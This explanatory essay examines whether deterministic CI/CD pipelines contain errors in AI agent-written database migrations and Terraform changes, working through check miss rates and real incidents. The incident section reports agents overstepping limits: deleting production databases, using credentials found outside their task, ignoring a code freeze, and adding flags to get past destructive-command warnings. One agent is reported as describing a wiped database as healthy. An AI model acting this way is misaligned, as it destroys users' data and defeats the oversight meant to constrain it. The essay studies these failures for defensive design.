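# Does routing AI-written code through deterministic pipelines contain agent errors?

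## What does splitting reasoning from execution promise?

In software that splits reasoning from execution, an AI model in the reasoning layer reads a request and works out what should happen. Conventional software in the execution layer, with no model inside it, then makes the change on the real system. The split appeals to teams that run databases and cloud servers, who want the speed of AI without letting a model type commands into systems where one bad command can destroy years of records. InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure* (2026) reports that HashiCorp, which makes the infrastructure tool Terraform, and its competitor Pulumi now present their products as the gate that an AI's changes must pass through.

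The AI is usually an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by writing files, running commands or calling other software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure* describes a loop in which the agent plans, executes, observes the result, reflects and repeats, without a person involved in each turn.

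### From a request to production

Much of the code at issue changes the structure or contents of a database. A script that does this is called a migration. *Active Record Migrations*, a guide to the database tool in the web framework Ruby on Rails, describes each migration as a new version of the database that adds or removes tables, columns or entries. Prisma, a maker of database tools, describes migration files as the exact operations that take a database from a known state to a new one. It also warns that a migration that removes a structure can delete the data in it, so engineers often read and edit the script before running it.

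Infrastructure as code applies a similar idea to whole systems. Engineers describe the servers, networks and databases they want in text files, and a tool creates, alters or deletes real ones until they match. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes the two main commands Terraform uses to do this. `terraform plan` reads the files, checks what exists at the cloud provider, and prints the differences, such as three servers to create and one database to destroy. It changes nothing, so it serves as a dry run. `terraform apply` makes a new plan, shows it to the user, and carries it out once the user confirms. A team can also save a plan to a file and give that file to `apply` later. Terraform then carries out the plan, including any deletions, without asking for confirmation, because providing the saved file counts as approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform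 apply command*.

Moustakis (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants and Infrastructure as Code*, points out that an edit as small as renaming a resource in the files can lead Terraform to destroy the existing resource and create a new one. If the resource is a live production database that customers depend on, the team may lose it. The files may also no longer match what is running, and an AI assistant that edits them has no built-in way of knowing.

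A deterministic pipeline sits between the agent's text file and the live system. It is a fixed sequence of automated steps that does the same thing whenever it gets the same code, data and system state. The agent usually saves its change on a branch, a separate line of work, and then opens a pull request, a proposed code change put up for checks and review. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that automated tests, builds and code scans run against the proposal while reviewers read the diff, the line-by-line listing of what changed. Once the required checks pass and the reviewers approve, someone merges the change into the main code. For infrastructure, the merge can start a further run, which HashiCorp divides into a plan, a cost estimate, a policy check and an apply. In the policy check, a program compares the plan with the organisation's written rules, such as a requirement that every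 database have encrypted storage. A check is any step that can stop a change before it runs, whether a test, a scanner, a rule, an AI reviewer or a person.

### Three ways to connect an agent to a live system

Writing on this subject tends to run together three arrangements that carry quite different risks.

In one design, direct action, the agent holds live credentials (the keys and passwords that let a program change production) and uses them as it works. Microsoft (2026) describes agents that take a plain-language request, reason over the cloud provider's interfaces and apply the changes through them, with approvals and guardrails in the same layer.

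Another is a menu of vetted operations, which people write and test in advance and the agent chooses among. Salesforce explains its agent-building product with a bank transfer. The model collects two account details and an amount from the customer. Human-written code then sets a variable called `validation_passed` to true only if the details are complete and the amount is under the limit. Until then, the platform leaves the transfer off the model's list of tools, so the model cannot call it, whatever it has inferred from the conversation. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) presents an academic version of the same design, in which source code fixes the workflow, including all its branches and tool calls, and the model reasons only within predefined steps.

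Finally, with agent-written code, the agent writes a new script, and a pipeline checks it and runs it. As Moustakis puts the rule, "The agent produces diffs, not deployments." Whether the pipeline can contain the agent's errors becomes a hard question here, because it runs an operation that nobody wrote or tested beforehand.

Real systems mix the arrangements. Richardson's *GenAI-based development platform* (2026) describes a "coding agent sandwich", in which ordinary code runs the working loop (wait for the build, fetch the next task, push the result) and calls an agent only for narrow jobs. But one of those jobs is to implement the task, which means writing new code. In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, Sharma and Hegde describe their system at Salesforce, where an agent traced which of several conflicting files controlled each service's processor allowance. A conventional optimisation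 program then calculated better values, and another agent wrote the pull request. People had vetted the program's arithmetic, but the edits to the files were new each time.

Advocates often defend agent-written code with arguments that fit a menu of vetted operations. *Use code for control flow, agents for reasoning* argues that code does not hallucinate a branch, and that malicious instructions cannot affect execution paths missing from the workflow. Both points hold when a person laid out the paths, but an agent that writes the script lays them out itself, and one of them may end in a deletion. *Deterministic Code in the Loop* uses deterministic code to execute "known transformations", but a new script for one particular database is not a known transformation. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower claim about a system between a menu of vetted operations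 and a fully agent-written script. Its model writes functions of 20 to 50 lines inside templates that people have already tested, and the paper argues that the model therefore cannot invent a wrong database schema. That protection covers the template but not the lines the model writes.

### The advocates' case

One good reason to have an agent write code, rather than do a task directly, is that a model's output varies between runs. AWS's *Reproducible Code Migration at Scale with AI-Generated Playbooks*, which is about moving programs to a newer version of a language, warns that two runs of an agent with identical code and inputs can change different files in different ways. An agent makes hundreds of decisions that depend on one another, so small differences add up. Sharma and Hegde found that the same code, usage data and goal could produce a different plan or pull request each time, and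 that neither better models nor extra reviewer agents fixed this. On simple tasks, Trooskens and colleagues found that direct calls to a model were 95% reproducible with its randomness set to zero, while code the model had written once was 100% reproducible.

Merced's *Deterministic Data Engineering With AI Harnesses* recommends letting the agent vary its output while drafting, when a different draft does no harm, and then freezing the result. The team puts the script under version control, tests it, reviews it and merges it. From then on, the same code runs every night with no model involved. Generating the code once can also be cheaper than calling the model for every transaction. In tests by Trooskens and colleagues, it cost less after about 17 transactions.

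Freezing the script also allows time for review between the agent's decision and its effect. Colleagues can spend a week reading the script in a pull request, running it on a copy of the data and arguing about it, whereas they may learn of an agent's direct action from its consequences. Merced describes how a team might use this time when moving about two hundred database views, which are stored queries, to a new platform. The agent first writes tests that compare row counts, checksums and sampled records from the old and new systems. It then translates the queries, reworking each one until the results match. A nightly rerun of the tests catches a change elsewhere that has broken eleven comparisons. Merced combined several real projects into this example, so it shows how the method should work but does not measure how often it does.

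Splitting reasoning from execution produces an audit trail with almost no extra work. HashiCorp's platform stores the plan, the policy results, the approvals and the record of what it applied, so after an accident investigators can reconstruct what changed, why it passed and who approved it. Salesforce observes that "the agent decided" is no answer in a compliance review. Salesforce was defending vetted operations, but its argument also applies to merged scripts, because they too are an exact record of what ran.

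In HashiCorp's design, the agent can save work to its own branches but never holds a cloud password. Each pipeline run gets a short-lived token, which the system revokes when the run ends. Each project can also have a separate cloud account, so that a run in one project cannot touch another's. Moustakis regards missing credentials as the only real guarantee. Models ignore written instructions, and a rule that blocks a dangerous command may fail once the agent wraps the command in a script. Moustakis advises teams to assume that the agent will one day attempt something destructive without asking, which will do no damage if the agent has no write access at that moment.

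The strongest argument for the split is that the agent never holds production credentials, but this prevents only accidents during the agent's own session. The pipeline still holds those credentials. An agent without the database password can write a line that empties the database, and if reviewers approve and merge the script, the pipeline will run that line with the permissions the agent lacked.

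Most of this case comes from parties with a stake in it. HashiCorp sells the control platform it recommends, Merced works for the data company Dremio and says so, and several of the *Compiled AI* team work at XY.AI Labs. Apart from a few measurements of consistency and cost, the case rests on engineering argument and experience. The argument is still sound on repeatability.

### Repeatable and correct

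A pipeline is deterministic if the same code, input data and system state always produce the same result. Determinism doesn't guarantee that the result is correct, meaning that it is what the person who asked for the change wanted.

Suppose a team asks an agent to delete the test accounts from a customer database, and the agent writes a script that removes every account with "test" in its email address. A customer named Testa loses her account, and would lose it again if the team restored the backup and reran the script.

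Trooskens and colleagues offer the best evidence that this gap is real. They measured consistency as entropy, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of runs on identical input that gave output *i*. If every run gives the same output, that output's share is 1 and *H* is 0, the perfect score, even if the output is wrong. Their model wrote code for 400 tasks, each of which required choosing the right function and filling in its parameters from a plain-language request. All 400 programs passed the syntax and execution checks, but 16 of them (4%) produced wrong values.

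A final check caught the sixteen programs by comparing their output with known correct answers. Trooskens and colleagues note that without this check, the programs would have run with no error message and been wrong every time. The tasks had unambiguous solutions, and the researchers already had the correct answers. A team that commissions a one-off migration often has no such answers, only a description of what it wants, and Trooskens and colleagues list the difficulty of writing an accurate description among the limits of their method.

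Code of this sort passes the available tests but does not do what its owner wanted. Code can also start out correct and become wrong later. In *Metadata-Driven AI*, Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) had a model write a small program that ranks bird species by the damage they cause to aircraft, using 10,000 reports from US airports. They write that once such a program is validated, its execution is "deterministic and free of hallucinations", and any remaining error is a programming error that someone can find and fix. They later consider what would happen if the airports began to report costs in thousands of dollars. Because the column names would not change, the program's own check would pass, and the program would return a believable but false result without warning. Pawlak and colleagues concede that a model which rewrote the analysis every time might have adapted, and they describe this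 as a drawback of reuse.

The "same state" condition is hard to meet too. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes to the target system can make the final effect differ from an earlier plan, and tells users to check the final plan again before applying it. Saving the plan fixes the list of actions, but if the infrastructure has since changed, those actions may no longer make sense. Repeatability is also a weaker argument for determinism in migrations. A migration normally runs only once on a given production database, so the main benefit of determinism is that a rehearsal predicts the real run, to the extent that its data and state resemble the real ones. A nightly deletion job does repeat, but if its rule is wrong, it deletes the wrong records every night.

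HashiCorp is confident in the design but grants that an agent's change can pass the agent's own checks and still be wrong. It also says that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to verifying and approving it. Under the split, the agent makes its error when it writes the script rather than when the action runs. The wrong line is already in the script when the pull request opens, and the pipeline will execute it as written unless a check stops it first, so the arrangement's safety depends on what those checks catch.

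## Which errors in an agent-written script survive the pipeline?

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete every customer account that nobody has used for two years. Of the company's 1,000,000 accounts, 40,000 qualify. Another 120,000 belong to active customers who sign in through an outside service, such as their employer's login system. The company's database does not record those sign-ins, so the last-login field on these accounts is empty. The agent's script replaces each empty field with a date in 1900, then selects every account with a last login more than two years ago. It would delete 160,000 accounts, three-quarters of them in use.

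Professional account administrators write scripts like this. The one in Practical 365's *Cleaning up Inactive Accounts* selects accounts whose last sign-in is more than 60 days old or empty, but it only blocks them, so an administrator can undo a mistake. A reporting script from TheITBros gives users with no recorded sign-in the earliest date the programming language can store, so they appear to have been idle for roughly 740,000 days.

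Yet the last-login field can be empty or wrong for someone who logs in every day. According to Okta's *Last Login field and Last Password Change field are blank*, it can be blank for accounts that a company manages in its own Windows directory. According to Simple JWT's *Settings*, this login library updates the field only if a developer turns that option on. On a forum for mapping software, JoelRogers reported that several single sign-on users had a last login of "Never" after weeks of logging in, and someone from another organisation replied that their organisation used the same field to remove inactive users. The field can also hold a false date, which a search for empty fields would miss. After a switch to single sign-on, woodyg84 (2025) found that a business system showed 31 December 1999 as the last sign-in for users who came in through the outside service, while the system's own accounts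 kept correct dates.

An agent that looked up what a blank sign-in date means might become more confident in its mistake. Microsoft's *How to detect and investigate inactive user accounts* gives two reasons for a blank date: the last sign-in attempt came before April 2020, or nobody has ever used the account. Both make deletion look safe. But when Balamurugan (2026) asked in *Samples without signInActivity* whether users without a date counted as inactive, a Microsoft moderator replied that the data might also be late or unrecorded. The moderator advised treating a missing date as "no available sign-in data".

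### One script, stage by stage

After the agent opens a pull request, a syntax check confirms that the script is valid code. The script also passes a type check, which confirms that each operation gets the kind of value it needs, because it compares a date with a date. The faulty line looks like good practice. In SQL, the usual database language, comparing an empty value with a date gives neither true nor false, so a plain comparison would not have deleted the 120,000 accounts. The agent added the substitute date so that the script would also delete accounts that nobody had ever used.

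The pipeline next tests the script on a small database of made-up accounts. The script correctly deletes an account last used three years ago and keeps one used last week. If every made-up account has a login date, no test runs the faulty line. Copying real accounts into the test database would help. About 12% of them have no login date, so a sample of 50 would include about six. But someone must still decide what the script should do with those six. If the agent decides, it will expect the script to delete them, and the test will pass.

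A dry run on the production database then reports that the script would delete 160,000 accounts. The count is accurate, but only a reader who expected about 40,000 would notice a problem. Anyone else could believe that 16% of a company's accounts have been idle for two years.

A reviewer could work out an expected number independently, for instance by counting accounts with no purchase, message or support request in two years. Checking five randomly chosen accounts from the selection by hand would also work. Three-quarters of the selected accounts are active, so the chance that all five are inactive is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. The reviewer would have to look at something other than the last-login field, because that field is blank for all the active accounts among them.

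The reviewer might instead read the code, mistake the line about 1900 for careful handling of missing data, and approve a script that is plausible but wrong. The pipeline would then run it with production credentials, delete 160,000 accounts and log a success. A cap on deletions per run might stop the script even if nobody had understood the flaw.

A similar failure, not involving AI, occurred at Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira. According to its post-incident review (Atlassian, 2022), one team asked another to delete an outdated app from customers' sites but supplied the identifiers of the sites themselves. The deletion software accepted either kind of identifier and gave no warning. Reviewers checked which function the script called and how, but not the identifiers. Atlassian also ran the script in staging, a separate system for rehearsals, but this could not reveal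 the mistake because those identifiers did not exist there. On 5 April 2022 the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. Monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions had gone through a standard process. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

### Which check can catch which error

Some errors in an agent-written script are visible in its text. To notice others, someone has to know facts about the live system, or facts that only the people who asked for the change have.

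| Error | How it might look in the account task | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed code | A missing bracket | Syntax and type checks |
| Wrong target environment | A trial deletion connects to the production database | Credentials that work in only one environment |
| Stale record of system state | The script uses last month's list of accounts | A fresh comparison with the live system just before the run |
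| Wrong selection condition | Empty login dates count as old ones | A dry run, compared with an independent estimate |
| Table locks under production load | Customers cannot log in while the deletion runs | A rehearsal under realistic traffic, or a check of activity on the live database |
| Wrong order of steps | The script deletes accounts before it copies the invoices the company must keep | A full rehearsal on realistic data, including a failure halfway through |
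| Misread intention | The requester counts a customer with a paid subscription as active, even without a login | Someone who knows what the requester wanted |

Malformed code is the easiest error to catch, because detecting it requires no information about the company. A script that targets the wrong environment is nearly as easy to catch if the team has separated its credentials. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment* describes a setup in which the job that releases software to staging holds only a staging token, so the production server rejects it. But the token doesn't help if staging settings end up in a script that the production job is allowed to run. That can easily happen when a request doesn't explain how the environments differ. In *AI can build the pipeline, but don't trust it for security*, Fritchey recounts asking an AI assistant to set up database migrations without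 saying how development and production should differ, and the assistant treated them the same.

Rechecking the live system just before the run catches stale records, such as a list that still includes an account its owner has since started using. It doesn't help when the system never recorded the information. In the account example, the employer sign-ins are missing from the database no matter how recently the script reads it, so the error is in the condition that interprets their absence.

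*The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes a real example of that mistake. Google engineers had configured a very large storage cluster to leave the first disk in each machine unused, for speed. A year later, an automated process treated machines with an unused first disk as having no storage set up and being safe to wipe. It erased all the data in the cluster. Google had live copies elsewhere, and concluded that it should be careful about letting automation rely on implicit signs of safety. The empty login field is also an implicit sign of safety.

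Lock problems are different because the script may be correct. Some database changes need an exclusive lock on a table, which blocks every other operation, including reads. If a long query is already using the table, the change has to wait for it, and later queries queue behind the change. In an empty test database, the lock lasts a fraction of a second. Dalessandro's *AI coding agents are writing your database migrations* describes an outage at the hosting company Railway in December 2025 that began with an ordinary command to add an optional column. The command was correct, but it had to wait for a long-running query. The article promotes a tool that estimates lock times before a merge, but the argument for checking the live database doesn't depend on that product, because neither the code nor the tests contain information about what else will be running.

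The order of steps matters most when a run stops partway. If a script deletes the accounts first and then fails while copying the invoices, the invoices may be gone. Running a script again can also do damage. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI-Generated Data Pipelines* (Bergh, 2026) gives the example of a script that adds 1,000 rows to a table, reports an error and runs again, leaving 2,000 rows. Bergh, whose company makes data-testing tools, points out that a person would probably look at the table before trying again, whereas an agent that gets an error code tends to repeat the command. A deterministic pipeline doesn't prevent this, because the second run starts from a different state and the same code correctly produces a different, unwanted result.

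When an agent misreads an intention, the cause is often something nobody wrote down. In Bergh's example, a company uses status code 9 for cancelled orders, which an agent can't infer from a column of whole numbers. Fritchey gave a server a temporary public internet address during set-up, but nothing in the project's files marked it as temporary, and the assistant tried to build the permanent database connection around it.

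### Why a misreading passes its own tests

When the agent writes a test, it compares the accounts the script selects with the accounts it thinks the requester wants to delete, which may differ from those the requester actually wants to delete. The test is useful for catching slips. If the agent meant two years and typed two months, the test will fail.

In the account example, however, the agent takes an empty field to mean a very old login, and the script does what the agent meant. Both sets contain the same 160,000 accounts, so the test passes. It would still pass if the requester had wanted to delete 40,000 accounts, or none. More tests based on the same understanding would not catch the error.

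Other material in the pull request has the same weakness. The agent may describe the script as removing inactive accounts, and the dry run may print "inactive accounts to delete: 160,000". An AI reviewer that learns about the task from that description will check the script against the agent's misunderstanding. A human reviewer can make the same mistake by comparing the code with the description and not with the original request.

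Errors in code can pass into the tests written for it. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 real pull requests from three scientific software projects. They kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of its tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone corrected it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

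In one case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function ended in an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error. Charoosaei and colleagues found that 83% to 91% of such tests still required the faulty behavior at the end of the project history they followed. The usual methods of generating tests also discard any test that fails on the current code, so they would have discarded the few that exposed a fault.

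The planted faults were mechanical edits, such as a changed comparison or constant, and the model worked from the code rather than a statement of its purpose. A stronger agent with a clear request might do better than these percentages suggest. But the result fits an earlier one in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), where a model became worse at recognising a correct test expectation when the code contained a bug, apparently because it judged the expectation by what the code did.

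One possible remedy is to have a model write the tests from the request alone. Ma and Eistv (2026) tried this on ten real bugs in Java code in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*. They wrote a plain-language requirement for each bug and asked five models to produce the expected results without seeing the program. The models' answers followed the requirements more closely than the program, but accuracy varied widely across bugs and models.

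This suggests that hiding the code removes one way for an error to spread. But Ma and Eistv based each requirement on the difference between the faulty program and its corrected version, so the requirement already covered the behaviour that the program got wrong. A request to delete accounts unused for two years doesn't specify what to do with accounts that have no login date. A second model might flag the gap, or it might make the same assumption as the first. To catch the error reliably, a check needs information from outside the agent's work, such as the external service's sign-in records or an administrator who knows that some customers never get a login date.

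### Counting the errors that escape

The miss rate of a check is the share of flawed changes that it lets through. An escaped error is a flaw that has passed every check and runs on the real system. The expected number of escaped errors is

escaped errors = changes × share flawed × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *mₙ*

where *m*₁ is the miss rate of the first check, *m*₂ is the miss rate of the second check on the flawed changes that the first let through, and so on.

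In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 agent-written scripts, 2% are flawed, or 20 scripts. The tests miss half of these, so 10 flawed scripts go to a human reviewer. If the reviewer also misses half, 5 get past review, but that rises to 8 if the reviewer misses 80% because flawed scripts that pass tests tend to look right.

The same reviewer could have both miss rates. Suppose 10 of the 20 flawed scripts contain obvious mistakes, and the reviewer would miss 2 of them. The other 10 look right, and the reviewer would miss 8. Given all 20, the reviewer misses 10, or 50%. But if the tests have already removed the 10 with obvious mistakes, the reviewer gets only the ones that look right and misses 80% of them. A team that measured its reviewers on a general mix of flawed scripts would put 50% into the formula and expect 5 escapes, but 8 would get through.

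Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked out the general case in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Let θ_A(*i*) be the probability that check A misses fault *i*, and θ_B(*i*) the same for check B. For a fault picked at random, the probability that both checks miss it is

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where E is the average over all faults. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the faults that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. People who simply multiply the two average miss rates are assuming that it is zero. In the example with 20 scripts, each average is 0.5, so their product is 0.25, and the covariance is 0.15. The probability that both miss is therefore 0.40, and 40% of 20 is 8.

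Littlewood and colleagues also proved that applying the same kind of check twice never does better than multiplying the miss rates would predict, and does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. A fault that the first check misses is probably a difficult one, so the second will probably miss it too. Two different kinds of check can beat the prediction if each is good at finding what the other misses.

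They illustrated this with an experiment on simulated railway-signalling programs. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, some by reading the code and others by running tests. In one program, the readers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers missed 49%. According to the model, two rounds of reading would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected and two rounds of testing would leave 32.9%. One round of each would leave only 17.9%, less than the 21.7% predicted by multiplying the averages, because the two methods tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the readers missed. In the other program, the two methods had a slight tendency to miss the same faults, and the combination would leave 19.9%, close to the 19.4% predicted by multiplication.

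The experiment covered sixteen faults and used students, so its percentages are weak evidence about professional reviewers or AI agents. The mathematical model is more general, but it assumes that the result of one check does not affect how people carry out the next. If reviewers read less carefully because all the tests have passed, more errors escape than the model predicts.

The number of checks is therefore a poor guide to the safety of an agent-written script. The syntax check, the type check and the agent's own tests all miss the account error every time, so each contributes a factor of 1 to the formula, and adding more checks of those kinds would not lower the miss rate. A second AI reviewer with the same information as the first is likely to add little. An independent count of inactive accounts could cut the miss rate sharply for this kind of error, even if it never caught a typing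 mistake.

The formula also shows why a more accurate agent doesn't necessarily lead to fewer accidents. If the agent's share of flawed scripts falls from 2% to 1% but the team merges 3,000 scripts instead of 1,000, the number of flawed scripts rises from 20 to 30. With the same miss rates, the number that get through the pipeline also rises by half.

Finally, the formula counts flawed scripts but doesn't measure the harm they do. A pipeline could stop 19 of the 20 flawed scripts and let through the one that deletes 120,000 active accounts. Littlewood and colleagues similarly distinguish finding many faults from making a program more reliable, since a few faults may cause most of the failures.

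### Scripts that run once and scripts that run many times

Determinism helps most when a team reviews a script once and then runs it a thousand times. If an agent does a routine job directly 1,000 times, with an independent 2% chance of getting it wrong each time, it will make about 20 mistakes. If the agent instead writes a script for the job, with a 2% chance of writing one that gets every run wrong, there is a 98% chance of no mistakes and a 2% chance of 1,000, so the average is still 20.

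Putting the work in a script has therefore not reduced the average number of mistakes by itself; the improvement comes from review. A team can't carefully examine 1,000 separate actions, but it can spend days on one script that will run 1,000 times. If the team's checks miss 40% of flawed scripts, as in the less favourable calculation above, the average falls from 20 mistakes to 8. Mistakes are also easier to fix, because a correction to the script applies to every later run. Google makes this last point about shared automation in general, and sees consistency as automation's main value for "well-scoped, known procedures".

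The same consistency means that a bad script makes its mistake everywhere. In *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, Google engineers Perot and Schulman (2018) describe a colleague who tried to have the disks erased on one rack of machines in the network that delivers Google's content to users. A faulty query selected every machine in that network, and the automation processed them all. Users got slower responses, and engineers spent two days cleaning up. An agent or a person working through the machines one at a time might have made the mistake on only a few, or stopped to ask why the list was so long.

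A repeated mistake can be easier to notice than an occasional one. If a nightly report is wrong in the same way every night, someone will probably complain within the week, and one correction will fix it. A deletion script, however, may do all its damage on the first night.

When a script is reused, its original review can also go out of date, as in the bird-strike example. Perot and Schulman describe a script that Google used to send retired network switches for removal. The data behind it later changed, and the script began to treat as retired all the load balancers of one type, which direct traffic entering the data centres. They kept working only because their out-of-service status had not reached the machines themselves. Google warns that automation that runs rarely is especially fragile, since months of changes can build up before anyone finds out that it no longer works. The account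 script could fail this way even if its first version were correct. If every customer had a login date when the team reviewed it, and the company introduced employer sign-in a year later, the next scheduled run would delete active accounts.

A successful earlier run is also weak evidence that a script will handle new inputs correctly. Atlassian's script first ran in production on 30 sites and deleted only the outdated app, as intended. The list for that run predated the misunderstanding between the teams and contained the right identifiers. The script had passed review, a rehearsal and that small production run before it received the list of 883.

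Determinism helps least with a one-off migration, because no later runs can benefit from a careful review or a correction. If an agent writes 1,000 different migrations, a team needs 1,000 reviews, each of which has to establish what that particular change should do. The team can still rehearse each migration faithfully, but in the account example, even a perfect rehearsal on a complete copy of the database would end with 160,000 deletions and no error message. Someone would have to know that the right number was 40,000 to notice the mistake.

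## What do the recorded data losses show?

The inactive-accounts script is an invented example, but AI agents have destroyed real databases. In most publicly described cases, the agent acted directly on the live system and no pipeline checked the change first. There are far fewer public accounts of an agent-written script destroying data after it passed review and went through a pipeline. Either pipelines stop most of these errors, or teams record the failures without mentioning that an agent wrote the code.

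### How Terraform deleted DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Grigorev, describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* how he lost the course platform on the evening of 26 February 2026. He was using Claude Code to move another project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

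Terraform records the real resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record that anything existed, so it planned to create everything from scratch. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he expected five or six new resources, but the plan listed a hundred. He had turned off the agent's permission checks, so the agent was already applying the plan while he thought about that number. He stopped it, but by then it had created some duplicate resources.

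Grigorev told the agent to identify the new resources and delete only those, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, from his other computer and gave it to the agent so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder over the current one. Without Grigorev noticing, the old state file replaced the new one, so Terraform's record now listed the live course platform.

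While deleting duplicates one at a time, the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. It wrote that Terraform had created the duplicates, so "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". Grigorev found this logical and let the command run. The command deleted the platform's database, network, load balancers and servers at about 11 p.m. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

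AWS also deleted the nightly backups, because the deletion request covered them as well as the database. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. AWS staff then found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored it about a day after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev had a pipeline for his application code, but he and the agent ran Terraform from a laptop, so infrastructure changes didn't go through one. Terraform worked correctly. `terraform destroy` would have deleted only the duplicates if it had used the state file from an hour earlier, but the old file had replaced that one, so the command deleted the course platform. The agent's argument would have been right if the state had been what Grigorev thought it was.

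A pipeline with one shared state file would probably have prevented the duplicates. It could also have printed the list of resources to be destroyed and waited for approval. Grigorev had already caught one bad plan that evening because it listed a hundred resources when he expected five or six, so he might well have caught another. But the case for `terraform destroy` would have sounded just as reasonable in a pull request. If a reviewer had approved it without reading the list, the pipeline would have deleted the same database.

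### Agents that held the keys

PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a post that a FreeBSD forum reproduced as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the hosting provider, Railway. The call bypassed any pipeline PocketOS might have had. Crane writes that the agent found the access token it used in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deleting stored data. Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so deleting the volume removed both.

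In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose customers build software by describing it, wiped a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, the user had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. But the agent had a working connection to the production database, and it ran a command that alters a database to match the description in the code. Bytebase sells software that controls access to databases, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but it is right that a freeze made only of instructions to the agent does not block commands the agent has permission to run.

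An agent asked to change one field in a database schema deleted 87 tables, according to a report on Claude Code's public bug tracker cited in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026). The project's settings file contained the address of the production database, and the tool the agent used didn't check which database it was changing. Madden, who writes for Prisma, blames the design of such tools. They block a destructive command with a warning that often names the option to switch it off, so an agent trying to finish its task adds that option.

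All three cases support Moustakis's argument for keeping production credentials away from agents, since none of the commands would have worked without them.

### One inspection command, two empty databases

Prisma's command `prisma migrate diff` reports how a database differs from a team's migration files. The command is normally harmless, but to make the comparison, older versions of Prisma may empty a second, disposable database, known as a shadow database, and replay all the migrations in it. If someone gives the production database's address as the shadow database's address, Prisma empties production without a confirmation prompt.

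Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* (July 2026) describes a company whose production pipeline would never have run this command. The pipeline allowed only two Prisma commands, one to apply finished migrations and one to report their status. But a developer had left a settings file with the production password in a temporary copy of the code. An agent working in that copy picked up the password and used production as both the database to inspect and the shadow database.

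Just before running the command, the agent wrote in its notes, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Just afterwards, it described production as completely healthy. Seventy-two seconds after the command, a returning user logged in and got a new, empty account. The agent had bypassed a well-restricted pipeline while trying to avoid making any change.

On 28 July 2026 a developer lost a database hosted by Supabase in the same way, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The fullest account, Antipov's (2026) Russian-language *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), draws on the developer's original Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database, with no pipeline in between, and let it run commands and repair the schema by itself.

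Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated migrations. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared entirely because the migrations didn't include them. The developer also lost user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from partial backups and other copies.

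A pipeline that keeps production credentials away from the agent is especially effective against this kind of accident, because the agent is trying to inspect or plan and so never proposes a deletion that a reviewer might wrongly approve. At DataTalks.Club, by contrast, the agent meant to delete something but was wrong about what the command would delete.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Amazon's recent outages are harder to classify because the company and the press disagree about AI's role in them. Neither reports any lost data.

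One of AWS's services was interrupted in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes beforehand (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Amazon blamed "user error", saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions) and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions, and Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon also denied a report of another incident at AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

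Both explanations of the December interruption could be true. An AI tool might have made a harmful change because someone had given it too much access. In that case, the interruption would resemble the direct-access losses, but Amazon's statement leaves out what the tool did and whether a pipeline was involved.

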